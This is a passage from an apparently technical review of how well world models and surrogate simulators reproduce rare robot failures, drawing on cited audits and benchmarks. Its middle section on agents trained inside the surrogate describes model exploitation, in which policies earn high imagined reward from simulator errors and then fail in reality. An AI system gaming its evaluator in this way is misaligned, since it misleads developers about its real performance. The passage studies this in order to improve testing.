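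As in importance sampling, the original environment produced every result and the surrogate only guided the search. A tester could do the same with a simulated car by copying the runs in which the car is getting closer to a failure. The original environment must be able to save and copy its state mid-episode, so the method can be used with a physics simulator but not with a real robot.

### A robot model fine-tuned on successes

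Surrogates may reproduce rare or unseen failures more easily for robots than for cyclones, because many robot failures combine familiar behaviours in new ways. A world model that has learned how a gripper moves, and that a cup stays put unless something touches it, has most of what it needs to show the gripper missing the cup.

In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that a surrogate can reproduce failures it has rarely or never seen. They built Prophet, a video world model in which robot policies can practise. They fine-tuned one version using only successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of real-robot recordings. It still generated realistic failures, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it.

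However, only the fine-tuning was limited to successes. Prophet had already trained on more than 31 million trajectories sampled from other robot datasets, which may well have included missed grasps. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by training every model from scratch. Zhang and colleagues call the generated failures "calibrated", but they support this with example videos, which can't show that a failure happens for the right reason or at the right rate. To test that, someone would have to replay the actions from real failed runs in Prophet, starting from the same images, and compare how often and in what way each attempt fails.

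There is indirect evidence that the failures are informative. After training in Prophet, three policies succeeded 24 to 30 percentage points more often on a real robot. As with World-Gymnast, though, success in training is weak evidence that a simulator can reproduce rare failures.

While recording demonstrations, the human operators sometimes moved an object in the middle of a task, and Prophet sometimes generates similar movements. The team regards this as a sign of how faithfully the model learned from its data, but it should worry a tester. A simulated tissue box that slides towards the gripper could turn a failure into a success, and a real robot working alone would get no such help.

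### Why generated extremes are often too mild

Many generative models draw random numbers from a bell curve and turn them into an outcome with a neural network. Let G(z) be the severity of the outcome that the network produces from the random numbers z, and suppose that it can't change faster than some fixed rate L:

|G(a) − G(b)| ≤ L × (distance between a and b)

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. If its average output is m, a standard result limits how often it can exceed that average by t or more:

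P(G(z) ≥ m + t) ≤ exp(−t² / 2L²)

The limit holds however many random numbers the network uses. It falls very fast as t grows, so the generator's outputs can't have a heavy tail, in which extremes become rarer only slowly. A larger L moves the limit further out but doesn't change its shape.

For example, suppose that the true severity exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. A generator with a single random input matches this perfectly except for the worst run in a thousand, where severity passes 10. By then its slope is about 11. To keep matching the true distribution, the slope would have to reach about 165 at the one-in-a-million level. If the training data contain too few extremes to teach it this and it continues in a straight line, the results are as follows:

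| Severity exceeds | True frequency | Generator's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 21.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 46.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 100 | 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10²⁸ |

A real network could have a slope of 165 or much more, so the theorem doesn't stop it from matching a one-in-a-million event. But it has to learn that slope from examples that are mostly missing from its training data. The theorem also matters less for a score with a natural maximum, such as the speed of a collision, because such a score can't have a heavy tail. A surrogate for such a score can still produce rare failures too seldom, as in the earlier 5% example.

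One remedy is to replace the bell curve with noise that has heavier tails. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) cites work in which this gave much better coverage of extreme values in detailed US weather data. But the developer must then choose how heavy to make the tails, which is hard without examples of extremes. The paper also argues that training pulls extreme forecasts towards the average, by an amount that depends on the error measure and the training data rather than on the network's design.

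### Adding the missing failures

The obvious remedy is to give the model more examples. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a global model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual atmospheric data. It predicts cyclone intensity better than specialised regional models, which earlier global AI models could not do.

Developers can also put more emphasis on the extremes already in a model's data. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) reports that a climate emulator with changes of this kind closely matched the rainfall and wind of the model it imitates up to the 99.9999th percentile, which only one value in a million exceeds. Climate data contains many values that extreme. The original model divides the world into some 57 million cells, each about 3 km wide, so a single global snapshot would have about 57 values beyond that percentile.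 A crash that happens once in a million trips, however, may not be in the data at all. As Sun and colleagues point out in the cyclone study, giving rare events more weight doesn't help with events that are absent.

A surrogate can also match the extremes without preserving the process that produces them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that some emulators largely reproduced the temperature extremes of the climate model they were trained on, including its errors. But the link between one summer day's land temperature and later ones faded within 8 days in the emulators, compared with 12 days in the original model. An emulator could therefore produce the right number of hot days but hot spells of the wrong length.

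Robot developers can stage failures, but only those they think of, and a robot made to drop a cup on purpose may not drop it the way it would under its own policy. Adding many staged failures to the training data can also make the model generate them too often, unless the developer corrects for their share of the data. Some developers have no failures to start from. For example, the data in the walking-robot audit in the next section contained no falls.

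If the original environment is a simulator, developers can use the surrogate to choose where to collect more data. They use the simulator to run the tests that the surrogate rates as risky, then add the results to the surrogate's training set, much as AK-MCS does near the failure boundary. Lancelin and colleagues propose training future emulators on the extremes their method finds. Those extremes come from a physical model, so this avoids the degradation that can occur when a generative model trains repeatedly on its own output. But as with AK-MCS, a failure may never enter the data if the surrogate confidently rates that test as safe.

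### Steering a world model towards a bad outcome

A tester can also search a world model for failures it is able to generate but rarely does. In *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026), the search works like this:

1. The tester fixes the starting images and the robot's actions, and describes a bad outcome in words, such as coffee beans spilling.
2. The world model draws random noise and turns it into a video. With the images and actions fixed, the noise alone determines what the video shows.
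3. A vision-language model judges whether the outcome occurs. The score is log P(yes) − log P(no).
4. The method adjusts the noise to raise the score, with a penalty if the noise stops resembling ordinary random noise. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten or twenty times.

Seo and colleagues first tried this on a simulated toy car whose steering reverses at random in 20% of time steps. Because they knew the car's exact rules, they could work out which of 5,000 action sequences could lead it into a forbidden circle. The steering method found most of these sequences and raised few false alarms. Without the penalty on unusual noise, it also predicted many failures that could not happen.

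The team then used a world model of a robot arm to replay the actions from 100 real failures. Steering detected 94% of them, compared with 54% for random sampling with the same amount of computation. But the test included no successful runs, so a method that always predicted failure would have scored 100%. The toy car experiment is therefore better evidence that steering can distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, although its world was far simpler.

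Steering can't produce events that the world model can't generate. Seo and colleagues tried to steer two versions of a driving model towards collisions. The version fine-tuned on collision videos produced them, but the original, which had no collision training, could not. They count an event as "plausible" only if the world model supports it, which may differ from what is physically possible. If the model wrongly simulates a closed lid as loose, steering may find a spill that could never happen.

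Finding a failure also does not show how likely it is, because steering searches only for the worst outcome. In the toy car, a crash that requires one reversal at a particular step has a probability of 20%, and one that requires reversals at ten particular steps has a probability of about one in ten million. The test records both only as sequences that can fail.

The penalty on unusual noise doesn't solve this. The robot-arm model uses 57,600 random numbers, and the sum of their squares is normally about 57,600, give or take 340. Suppose a spill occurs only when the noise lies five standard deviations out in one particular direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. That adds only about 25 to the sum, so a check on the total would be unlikely to detect it. The method's other checks also use averages over the noise, so they could miss a shift spread thinly across all 57,600 numbers.

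Weather researchers use a similar technique. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, the altered storm took a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. An emergency planner can use such a storm as a scenario without knowing its probability, which an insurer would need to set a premium.

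A tester could estimate the failure rate by drawing new noise around the steered version and weighting each video, as in importance sampling. But this would be the failure rate in the world model, not in the original environment.

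## Whether errors build up over an episode and agents exploit them

Even a world model that can reproduce a failure may not produce it in the right runs, because most of its predictions start from earlier predictions instead of real observations. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes a learned simulator for walking robots that works this way. The simulator takes the robot's last 32 states (joint angles, speeds and so on) and motor commands, and predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later. This prediction joins the history, and the oldest state drops out. The policy then chooses its next command from the predicted state, and the cycle repeats. After 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, every state in the history is a prediction. An error in the first prediction can affect every later one, and researchers call this build-up compounding error.

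### The worst case

Suppose that at every step, the world model's distribution of next states is within ε of the true one in total variation. In other words, the two distributions never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event. Now run the same agent in both environments from the same start, and pair up the runs so that they stay identical for as long as possible. The two distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, so a pair that is still identical has at least that chance of staying identical for another step. After H steps, the chance is at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. Identical runs end the same way, so only the pairs that have separated can change the failure probability:

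|P(fail in the world model) − P(fail in the original)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this overlap argument to sharpen a standard result about an agent's expected reward. It also gives an example that reaches the worst case. One environment stays in a good state forever, while the other has a small chance ε at each step of moving permanently into a bad state. If the bad state is a failure and the world model leaves out this transition, the model misses every failure, and its estimate of the failure probability over H steps is too low by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ.

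For an agent that fails once in a million episodes of 1,000 steps, Hε is below the failure rate only if ε is below one in a billion. With a larger ε, the bound allows a world model that shows no failures at all. To guarantee the failure rate to within 10%, ε would have to be one in ten billion. No tester could confirm such accuracy by comparing predictions with recordings. At 50 steps a second, recording a billion steps takes 231 days, and an error of one in a billion would show up in about one of those steps. With an ε of one in a thousand, which would be excellent for a learned model, the bound allows the two failure probabilities to differ by 63 percentage points.

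### Why real errors are often smaller

The bound assumes that any departure from the true run could turn a safe episode into a failure, and that nothing corrects it. Many departures, such as a misplaced shadow, don't affect the outcome. Others push some runs towards failure and some away from it, so their effects on the failure rate partly cancel, although the simulator may still be wrong about which runs fail. The agent also corrects some errors itself. If the world model puts the car ten centimetres too far left, a competent driving policy steers it back.

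*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that takes such corrections into account by measuring the error as a distance. If each prediction is off by at most e, and the true system multiplies an existing gap by at most L at each step, then after k steps

gap ≤ e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With an error of 1 millimetre per step, the gap after 100 steps is at most 1 centimetre if L is 0.9, 10 centimetres if L is 1, and 138 metres if L is 1.1. The bound is proved for two rollouts that receive the same commands. When an agent reacts to what it observes, L must describe the agent and its environment together, and a good controller lowers it.

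Contact can raise L sharply, as in the earlier case of the gripper that misses a handle by a millimetre. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists tasks with a lot of contact among those where long rollouts are most fragile. Rare failures often happen at such moments, or when the agent's corrections stop working. For example, a car's L is low while it holds its lane but rises once it starts to skid. A world model can therefore stay accurate through thousands of ordinary runs and lose accuracy just as a run begins to go wrong.

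Some errors in long rollouts occur because the world model lacks a mechanism, and making its other steps more accurate would not remove them. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, studied a world model of a simulated two-legged walker. As they lowered the ground friction in the physics simulator, the walking policy's reward fell from about 650 to about 200. They then gave the world model the first five observations from runs at each friction level and let it continue. Over 64 steps, the irregularity of the body's vertical motion changed with friction in the physics simulator but not in the world model. Over 16 steps, it changed in neither, because slipping takes several footfalls to show, so a check that short could not have exposed the problem. However, five observations cover less than one stride, so they may have contained too little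 evidence of the slippery ground for any model to use.

### An audit of the Robotic World Model

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on long rollouts. Singh, an independent researcher, used the released code for the Robotic World Model, one trained copy of the model, and a recording of ten 20-second simulated episodes in which ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, trots over flat ground.

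Singh rebuilt the model, checked that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, and then trained 101 simulators. Singh also built a separate physics model of the robot to test policies. In that model, the developers' walking policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes. The audit covers one robot with one gait and involved no hardware. Singh trained the simulators on about 8,000 recorded steps, while the developers report using 6 million.

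The usual way to train such a model is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each step from the true previous states. Li, Krause and Hutter instead had their model predict the next eight steps from its own output and trained it to reduce the error over all eight. Singh compared the two methods on episodes kept out of the training data, and separately tested a trained model after deleting 30% of its weights to make it smaller. The second row of the table shows how much of the model's advantage over a forecast of "no change" remained.

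| Length of rollout | 1 step | 24 steps (0.5 s) | 100 steps (2 s) | 368 steps (7.4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with teacher forcing, as a multiple of the error with rollout training | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Advantage kept after deleting 30% of the weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

Training on the model's own rollouts gave better forecasts than teacher forcing at 368 steps on all ten episodes. At one step, teacher forcing was slightly better, though on only six of the ten. A developer who checked only one-step forecasts would have chosen the wrong training method for long forecasts. They would also have thought the smaller model was nearly as good as the original, even though its long forecasts were worse than predicting no change.

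Singh traced the reversal to whether the simulators amplify or shrink small errors. Two copies of a simulator started from almost identical internal states and received the same commands. If the simulator had been trained to predict one step ahead, the gap between the copies grew by about 84% a second. If it had been trained on runs of eight of its own predicted steps, the gap shrank by about 35% a second. At those rates, over 7.4 seconds, a small error grows about 90-fold in the first case and shrinks to about 4% of its original size in the second. A simulator that shrinks errors can still be inaccurate, though, because it can settle on the wrong motion, and the developers' released model predicts well even though it amplifies small errors.

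Image-based models show a similar pattern. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three of them on the same recorded robot commands. Their images look about equally good at first, but by step 100 one model's images are badly corrupted in all three examples, while a model trained on its own predictions degrades less.

### Uncertainty estimates that are far too small

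A follow-up version of the Robotic World Model makes five predictions at each step and uses their disagreement to estimate its uncertainty. If this estimate were reliable, a tester could trust the rollouts with little disagreement and rerun the others in the original environment. Singh found that the disagreement ranks errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and actual error at 100 steps.

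The estimated errors were far too small. An error margin of one standard deviation should cover about 68% of outcomes, but at 100 steps these margins covered 4.6%. To reach 68%, they would have to be 6.6 times wider at one step, 31 times at 100 steps and 42 times at 368. One reason is that the five predictors share most of their network, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Another is that the released code averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to all of them, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%.

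Errors of this size would make a method such as AK-MCS unreliable, because it depends on the surrogate's error estimates. If the true standard deviation were 31 times the surrogate's estimate and the errors followed a bell curve, the chance of a wrong verdict at the method's stopping threshold would be about 47% instead of 2.3%. The ranking could still help a tester decide which runs to repeat first.

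Singh also looked for a signal that would show, during a rollout, when the predictions had become worse than assuming nothing had changed. A score based on physical consistency did no better than chance. Resetting the simulator to the true state whenever a warning signal fired worked less well than resetting it the same number of times on a fixed schedule, even when the signal was disagreement among the predictors.

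### Agents trained inside the surrogate

Li, Krause and Hutter built the Robotic World Model mainly to train policies. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong, a problem called model exploitation. They saw this early in training, when the predicted reward rose above the true reward. The two later converged, and the finished policies walked on real robots, so a policy that exploits a simulator's errors at first can still end up working.

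Singh's rebuilt simulators had a worse flaw: their training recording contained no falls. Three policies trained in versions with a single predictor earned imagined rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released model. In these simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall, but in the physics model the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The policies had moved into conditions 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those the developers' own policy visits, and the simulators still predicted rewarding motion there.

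Making the model more accurate did not reliably produce better policies. Singh fine-tuned the released model on data from the physics model, saved 18 copies at different stages, and trained two or three new policies in each. All 18 predicted the physics better than the released model at one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them mostly produced failing policies, which scored below 0.15 on a scale where standing still scores 0.07 and the developers' policy scores 0.94. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this. Only two of the 18 were more accurate than the released model at 100 steps, so the failures may be partly due to fine-tuning improving short forecasts at the expense of long ones. Singh does not claim to know the cause. Training was also short because it ran on a laptop, and even policies trained in the released model fell in about a third of episodes.

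*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is nearly unavoidable. It defines a world model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true environment. When the set of policies is large enough, such as one that includes every way of assigning probabilities to actions, any model that doesn't order all policies correctly contains such a reversal, except in trivial cases where all policies score the same. The paper also bounds the size of the reversals. By its rule of thumb, if an agent can earn up to 1 point per step over about 1,000 steps, ruling out reversals of more than 10 points requires a per-step error below one in 100,000.

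### Agents only tested there

A fixed agent doesn't adapt to the surrogate, so it doesn't learn to exploit the surrogate's errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them. So Singh's policies that fell in every physics episode are a poor guide to how wrong a surrogate will be about an agent trained elsewhere.

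The results on long rollouts do apply to evaluating fixed policies, because Singh obtained them by replaying recorded commands, without training a policy. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) likewise reports that learned models become less reliable at evaluating fixed policies as tasks get longer. The uncertainty results also apply, because they didn't involve policy training either.

A simulator's inability to predict falls is also a problem when testing agents that never trained in it. Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history leading up to real falls in the physics model, and they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The released model missed all eight falls it was tested on. These falls came from policies trained inside the simulators, and those policies had often strayed far from the training data. But an agent that has never encountered the simulator can reach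 equally strange conditions after an unlucky push or a mistake, and often will in the rare runs that end in failure.

World models can both overestimate and underestimate how often a fixed policy succeeds. *GroundedDream* (2026) compares several training stages of one robot policy in world models and in a physics simulator, from matched starting conditions. Two of the world models overestimated success, most of all for the weakest versions of the policy. The paper attributes this to training mainly on successful demonstrations, which leads a model to predict success too often when a policy departs from them. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a world model makes an object vanish after the robot has picked it up and a simple pass-or-fail judge records a failure. Rerunning failed tests in the original environment would expose these false failures but not the false successes.

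One of Singh's tests shows how large the error can be for a fixed policy. Singh trained a new simulator from scratch on 6 million steps from the physics model, and it predicted those physics more accurately than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the developers' policy fell in 39% of episodes inside the new simulator, about 30 times as often as in the physics model, and never fell inside the released simulator. The new simulator had known design flaws, including too little training, but the problem did not show in its error over the first two seconds. At 368 steps, its error was more than twice the released simulator's.

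Repeated testing can also become a slow form of optimisation, much like training. If a developer tries a hundred versions of an agent in a surrogate and keeps the one with the fewest failures, some of that version's apparent safety will come from errors in the surrogate, even though no single version was designed to exploit them.

### Checking whole episodes with the agent in control

Singh also ran the developers' policy inside the released model and the 18 fine-tuned copies to see whether this would identify the simulators that produce good policies. The policy's success at following commands and the disagreement between the five predictors were both good guides to how well newly trained policies walked, with rank correlations of about 0.8. Error at one and eight steps ranked the simulators partly backwards, and the three simulators with the lowest error at either length all produced failing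 policies.

This supports testing with an agent in control, but the evidence is limited. All 19 simulators descend from one model, and Singh warns that the test may mostly measure how far each copy has moved from it. The comparison was also secondary, and the audit did not settle its main questions about which checks work best. The evidence is weaker still for rare failures, because imagined falls were too infrequent in every simulator to rank the simulators, and the useful signal came from ordinary walking.

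A tester should therefore compare the surrogate with the original over episodes as long as those it will be used for, with the agent choosing its own actions in both. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends such tests for fixed policies, separate from any test of how well policies train in the model. Two seconds of close agreement under recorded commands is weak evidence that the surrogate will match the original over a 20-second task.

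Full-length comparisons use up recorded data quickly. Singh's ten episodes contain only 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps. An early version of the audit counted 3,200 stretches, but they overlapped so much that only four were independent.

Shorter rollouts would need a less accurate simulator and less data. Developers who train policies in world models often limit rollout length for this reason, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*. A tester, however, can't stop an episode before the failure happens. *WoVR* (2026) starts some of its training rollouts in the middle of a task, near states where the current policy has failed, so that fewer errors build up before the point where it might fail again, and a tester could do the same.

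Suppose an agent reaches a dangerous situation once in 100,000 episodes and then fails one time in ten, usually within 50 steps, so that its overall failure rate is one in a million. If the tester starts the surrogate in that situation, the bound becomes informative once ε is below one in 500. For the whole 1,000-step episode, ε would have to be below one in a billion. As with Waymo's staged hazards, the tester still has to know about the situation and how often it arises. The tester can also limit the comparison with the original to those 50 steps, provided it starts from the same dangerous situations.

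## Whether agreement on success rates extends to failures

Most developers who run whole episodes with the agent in control compare success rates. *WorldArena* (2026) is typical. It trained five versions of a robot policy on between 10% and 100% of the same data, so that some were better than others. It then ran each version in a world model and in the physics simulator RoboTwin, and correlated the two lists of success rates. Success rates in the world model Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in the simulator, while those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less well. Both world models gave higher success rates than the simulator, which the paper attributes to "partial overfitting to successful trajectories".

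### How two environments can agree on every rate and on no failure

Suppose a tester runs three agents on the same ten tests in both environments, with these invented results:

| Agent | Tests failed in the original | Tests failed in the surrogate | Success rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 90% |
| B | 3, 5 | 1, 8 | 80% |
| C | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 8, 9 | 70% |

The surrogate misses every real failure, even though its success rates correlate perfectly with those in the original environment and the average error is zero. A developer who fixed every failure found in the surrogate would not fix any that occur in the original.

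If failures are common enough, two environments with equal failure rates must have some failures in common. When an agent fails a share p of the tests in each environment, the share it fails in both is at least 2p − 1. At a failure rate of 70%, that is at least 40% of the tests. When p is one half or less, equal rates no longer guarantee any overlap. Comparing results test by test doesn't help much either, unless the tester looks separately at the tests that failed. At a failure rate of one in a million, two environments with no failures in common still give the same result on 99.9998% of tests.

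### What WorldFailBench found

WorldFailBench, the source of the cloth-and-basket example, compares the failures themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models against two physics simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They tested one model, BWM, only against RoboTwin. They ran three agents on ten tasks in LIBERO, five agents on 20 tasks in RoboTwin, and four versions of an agent on each of two tasks with the G1, with 50 runs per agent on each task. Each world-model run started from the first image and robot state of an original run, and the agent chose its own actions from there.

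Two experts labelled each failure by type and stage. A planning failure means the agent chose the wrong object, goal or order of steps, and an execution failure means it attempted the right thing but did it incorrectly. The stage is the part of the task where the run failed, such as grasping or placing. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents a second time in both simulators, from the same starting scenes, to see how much the results vary by chance.

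The table gives the RoboTwin results. The correlations are across the five agents within each task, averaged over tasks. The last column is the average error in how often planning and execution failures occur.

| Environment compared with the original runs | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Error in failure types (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin itself, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 |
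| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 |

DW05 was the best at predicting which agents succeed more often, but it gave almost no information about which agents fail at which stage. Chance can't explain this, because repeated RoboTwin runs reproduced the failure stages nearly as well as the success rates.

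In one task, five agents had to arrange three blocks by size. One agent failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%, and the main failure shifted from grasping to placing for all five agents. BWM's figures for the same agent were much closer to RoboTwin's, at 66% and 10%.

The results are weaker evidence about surrogates that match success rates well, because none of these seven did. Even DW05's 0.597 is far below the roughly 0.95 that some other studies report, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the models that reached those figures, such as Runway's. The first two columns of the table are also correlated, at about 0.7 across the seven models, so a model that matched success rates much better might match failures somewhat better too.

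Ctrl-World's score of only 0.173 here is odd, because it closely matched the same simulator in *WorldArena*. The WorldArena agents were versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data. Zhang and colleagues included two other kinds of policy and computed the correlation separately for each task. Either difference could have lowered the score, which is a reason for developers to be wary of any single correlation quoted for a world model.

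### Small changes that turn success into failure

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduce failures caused by small changes to the scene. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps, and ran the agent ten times in the original simulator at each step. For each simulator, they chose 60 pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, and measured those rates again with new random seeds. They then ran the same agent ten times in each world model at both steps of every pair.

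One RoboTwin task was to adjust a bottle. The agent succeeded in every run when the bottle was turned 60 degrees from its starting angle and failed in every run at 80 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted that the extra turn would make the agent more successful, and one predicted no change. Only A2World and GE-Sim predicted a decline, and both predicted 20 percentage points when the actual decline was 100.

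In 400 of the 420 comparisons on RoboTwin (seven models on 60 pairs), the world model understated how much the change affected success. The comparisons are not independent, because all seven models faced the same pairs. Even the best model for each kind of change got the direction right in only 59% to 76% of cases, compared with at least 95% when the team ran RoboTwin again.

The figure of 400 out of 420 is partly a result of the team choosing pairs where success changes sharply in the original. When success falls from 100% to 0%, a surrogate can only match the change or understate it. Suppose a world model shows the same collapse one step later, between 80 and 100 degrees. It would predict no change between 60 and 80 degrees, and would count as missing the boundary. The team ran the models only at the two ends of each pair, so the results can't distinguish a missed boundary from a misplaced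 one. That would require running each model along the whole range of angles. Either error would still make the model miss the failure at 80 degrees.

On LIBERO, the world models often predicted success rates that were too low. When a book's angle changed from 40 to 50 degrees, one agent's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% at both angles. They missed no failures, but their predictions didn't show that 50 degrees was riskier than 40.

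### Predicting success when the action should fail

The bottle results mix two possible errors, because the agent may behave differently in the world model and the world model may respond wrongly to what the agent does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, looked at the second error alone by fixing the actions in advance. They took actions that complete a task and altered them in one of six ways that should make it fail, such as a weak grip, an early release or an approach that overshoots the object. They define a model's optimism bias as the probability that it shows success anyway:

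OB = P(the model shows success | the altered actions fail in reality)

Across 12 model configurations, the share of failures preserved (1 − OB) ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%. Wan 2.1, a general text-prompted video generator, had the highest share. But it completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, so it may have got some failures right just because it often shows failure.

Most worryingly, the smaller version of DreamDojo preserved fewer failures after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, most of them successful. The share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed rose from 14% to 92%. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that rarely shows success has fewer chances to show it wrongly. Still, a developer who looked only at ordinary tasks would have seen a large improvement. Using a larger model did not help either, as the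 version with seven times as many parameters preserved only 12.8% of failures before the extra training.

MiraBench may penalize models for correctly showing success, because Yang and colleagues assumed from basic physics that the altered actions would fail and did not carry them out. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran actions altered in similar ways, and 1,196 of 1,680 in one test set still succeeded. That set included mild alterations, so the share that would succeed in MiraBench could be much smaller.

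### Can training fix the optimism?

In the most direct defense of world models, Xu, Hu and colleagues argue that developers can train much of the bias away. They altered the actions in successful recordings, ran the altered actions in a simulator or on a real arm, and trained existing world models on the results. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a model trained only on the standard data rated about 80% of failures as successes. With the new data, this fell to between 30% and 43% in four separate training runs. On the real arm, the share of failures that the model predicted would look more like successes fell from 90% to 33%, in two sets of 15 tests.

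The kind of failures used in training mattered as well as the number. With equal amounts of data, the model learned to separate success from failure much better from altered recordings than from new failures by the agent. This makes sense, because an altered recording gives a second outcome from the same starting point, and only the actions can explain the difference. However, the main test used the same kinds of alteration as the training. When the team left one kind out of the training data, the improvement carried over to that kind unevenly, which is a problem for catching failures that nobody has anticipated.

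A model can also rate fewer failures as successes without getting better at telling the two apart, so a tester needs to know how often it makes the opposite error too. On another group of LIBERO tasks, the retrained model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it rated 99% of successes as failures.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the bias without collecting new robot failures. They had their world model generate videos of altered actions and rewarded it when the videos had no visible faults, such as an object rising with a gripper that has missed it. Human raters found faults in how the robot and objects interacted in 48% of 160 test videos before this training and 6% after it. But a video without visible faults can still show the wrong outcome, such as a gripper catching a cup that it would really have knocked over. GE-Sim 2.0 had faults in only 7.5%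 of the same tests, yet WorldFailBench found that a version of it gave no useful information about failure stages on RoboTwin.

### More favourable results from real robots

Ma and colleagues compared their own world model, GigaWorld-1, with real robots. Their benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recordings of eight kinds of task, about half of them made by robot policies that sometimes failed. Human raters scored each generated episode against the real one from the same starting point:

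- 3 if the outcome is right and the video is accurate
- 2 if the outcome is right but the video is flawed
- 1 if the outcome is wrong but the video is stable
- 0 if the outcome is wrong and the video falls apart

Matching episodes one by one is a better test than comparing success rates, because the surrogate has to fail on the same episodes as the environment it replaces. But the score combines the outcome with video quality, so an average can mislead. For example, a model that always scores 2 gets every outcome right, while a model that scores 3 on half the episodes and 1 on the rest has the same average but gets half the outcomes wrong.

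GigaWorld-1's success rates followed the real ones more closely than those of three models from a public competition, which often predicted too much success. Ma and colleagues checked this on whole tasks and on parts of tasks, dividing packing fries, for example, into moving the box, opening it, pouring the fries and pressing down on the box. The result is encouraging because success rates for each part give some information about where an agent fails. The headline improvement of 14.9% is less relevant because it refers to an average of six measures of video quality and accuracy. Ma and colleagues still list overly optimistic predictions about failures that depend on contact as a problem to solve, and say that their benchmark doesn't cover "safety-critical autonomy".

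The world models in WorldFailBench also made smaller errors about failure types on the real G1 than on the simulators, between 9 and 24 percentage points. A2World's correlation for failure stages was 0.47 on a task of sweeping up trash but 0.05 on a task of collecting clothes. Each figure compares only four versions of an agent, and the team did not repeat the real runs to measure chance variation. The better results may mean that simulated scenes are harder to predict for models that learned mainly from real video, or that these two tasks are easier to predict.

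### From common failures to rare ones

All of these failures are common. The agents on the G1 succeeded in 28% to 78% of runs. A failure mode that occurs once in a thousand runs has only a 5% chance of appearing in 50 runs. The search for boundaries also kept only changes of at least 30 points. So these results, good or bad, don't directly show how well a world model reproduces a one-in-a-million failure.

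A missed boundary probably does more harm when failures are rare. For example, a bottle might be turned past the critical angle in one of every thousand runs, and the agent might always fail in those runs. If the agent also fails in half of its other runs, its true failure rate is 50.05%. A surrogate that misses the boundary but is otherwise accurate gives 50%, a difference too small to notice. If the agent never fails in its other runs, its true failure rate is one in a thousand, and the same surrogate gives zero. A surrogate that predicts only a 20-point drop in success past the critical angle gives one in 5,000, which is five times too low.

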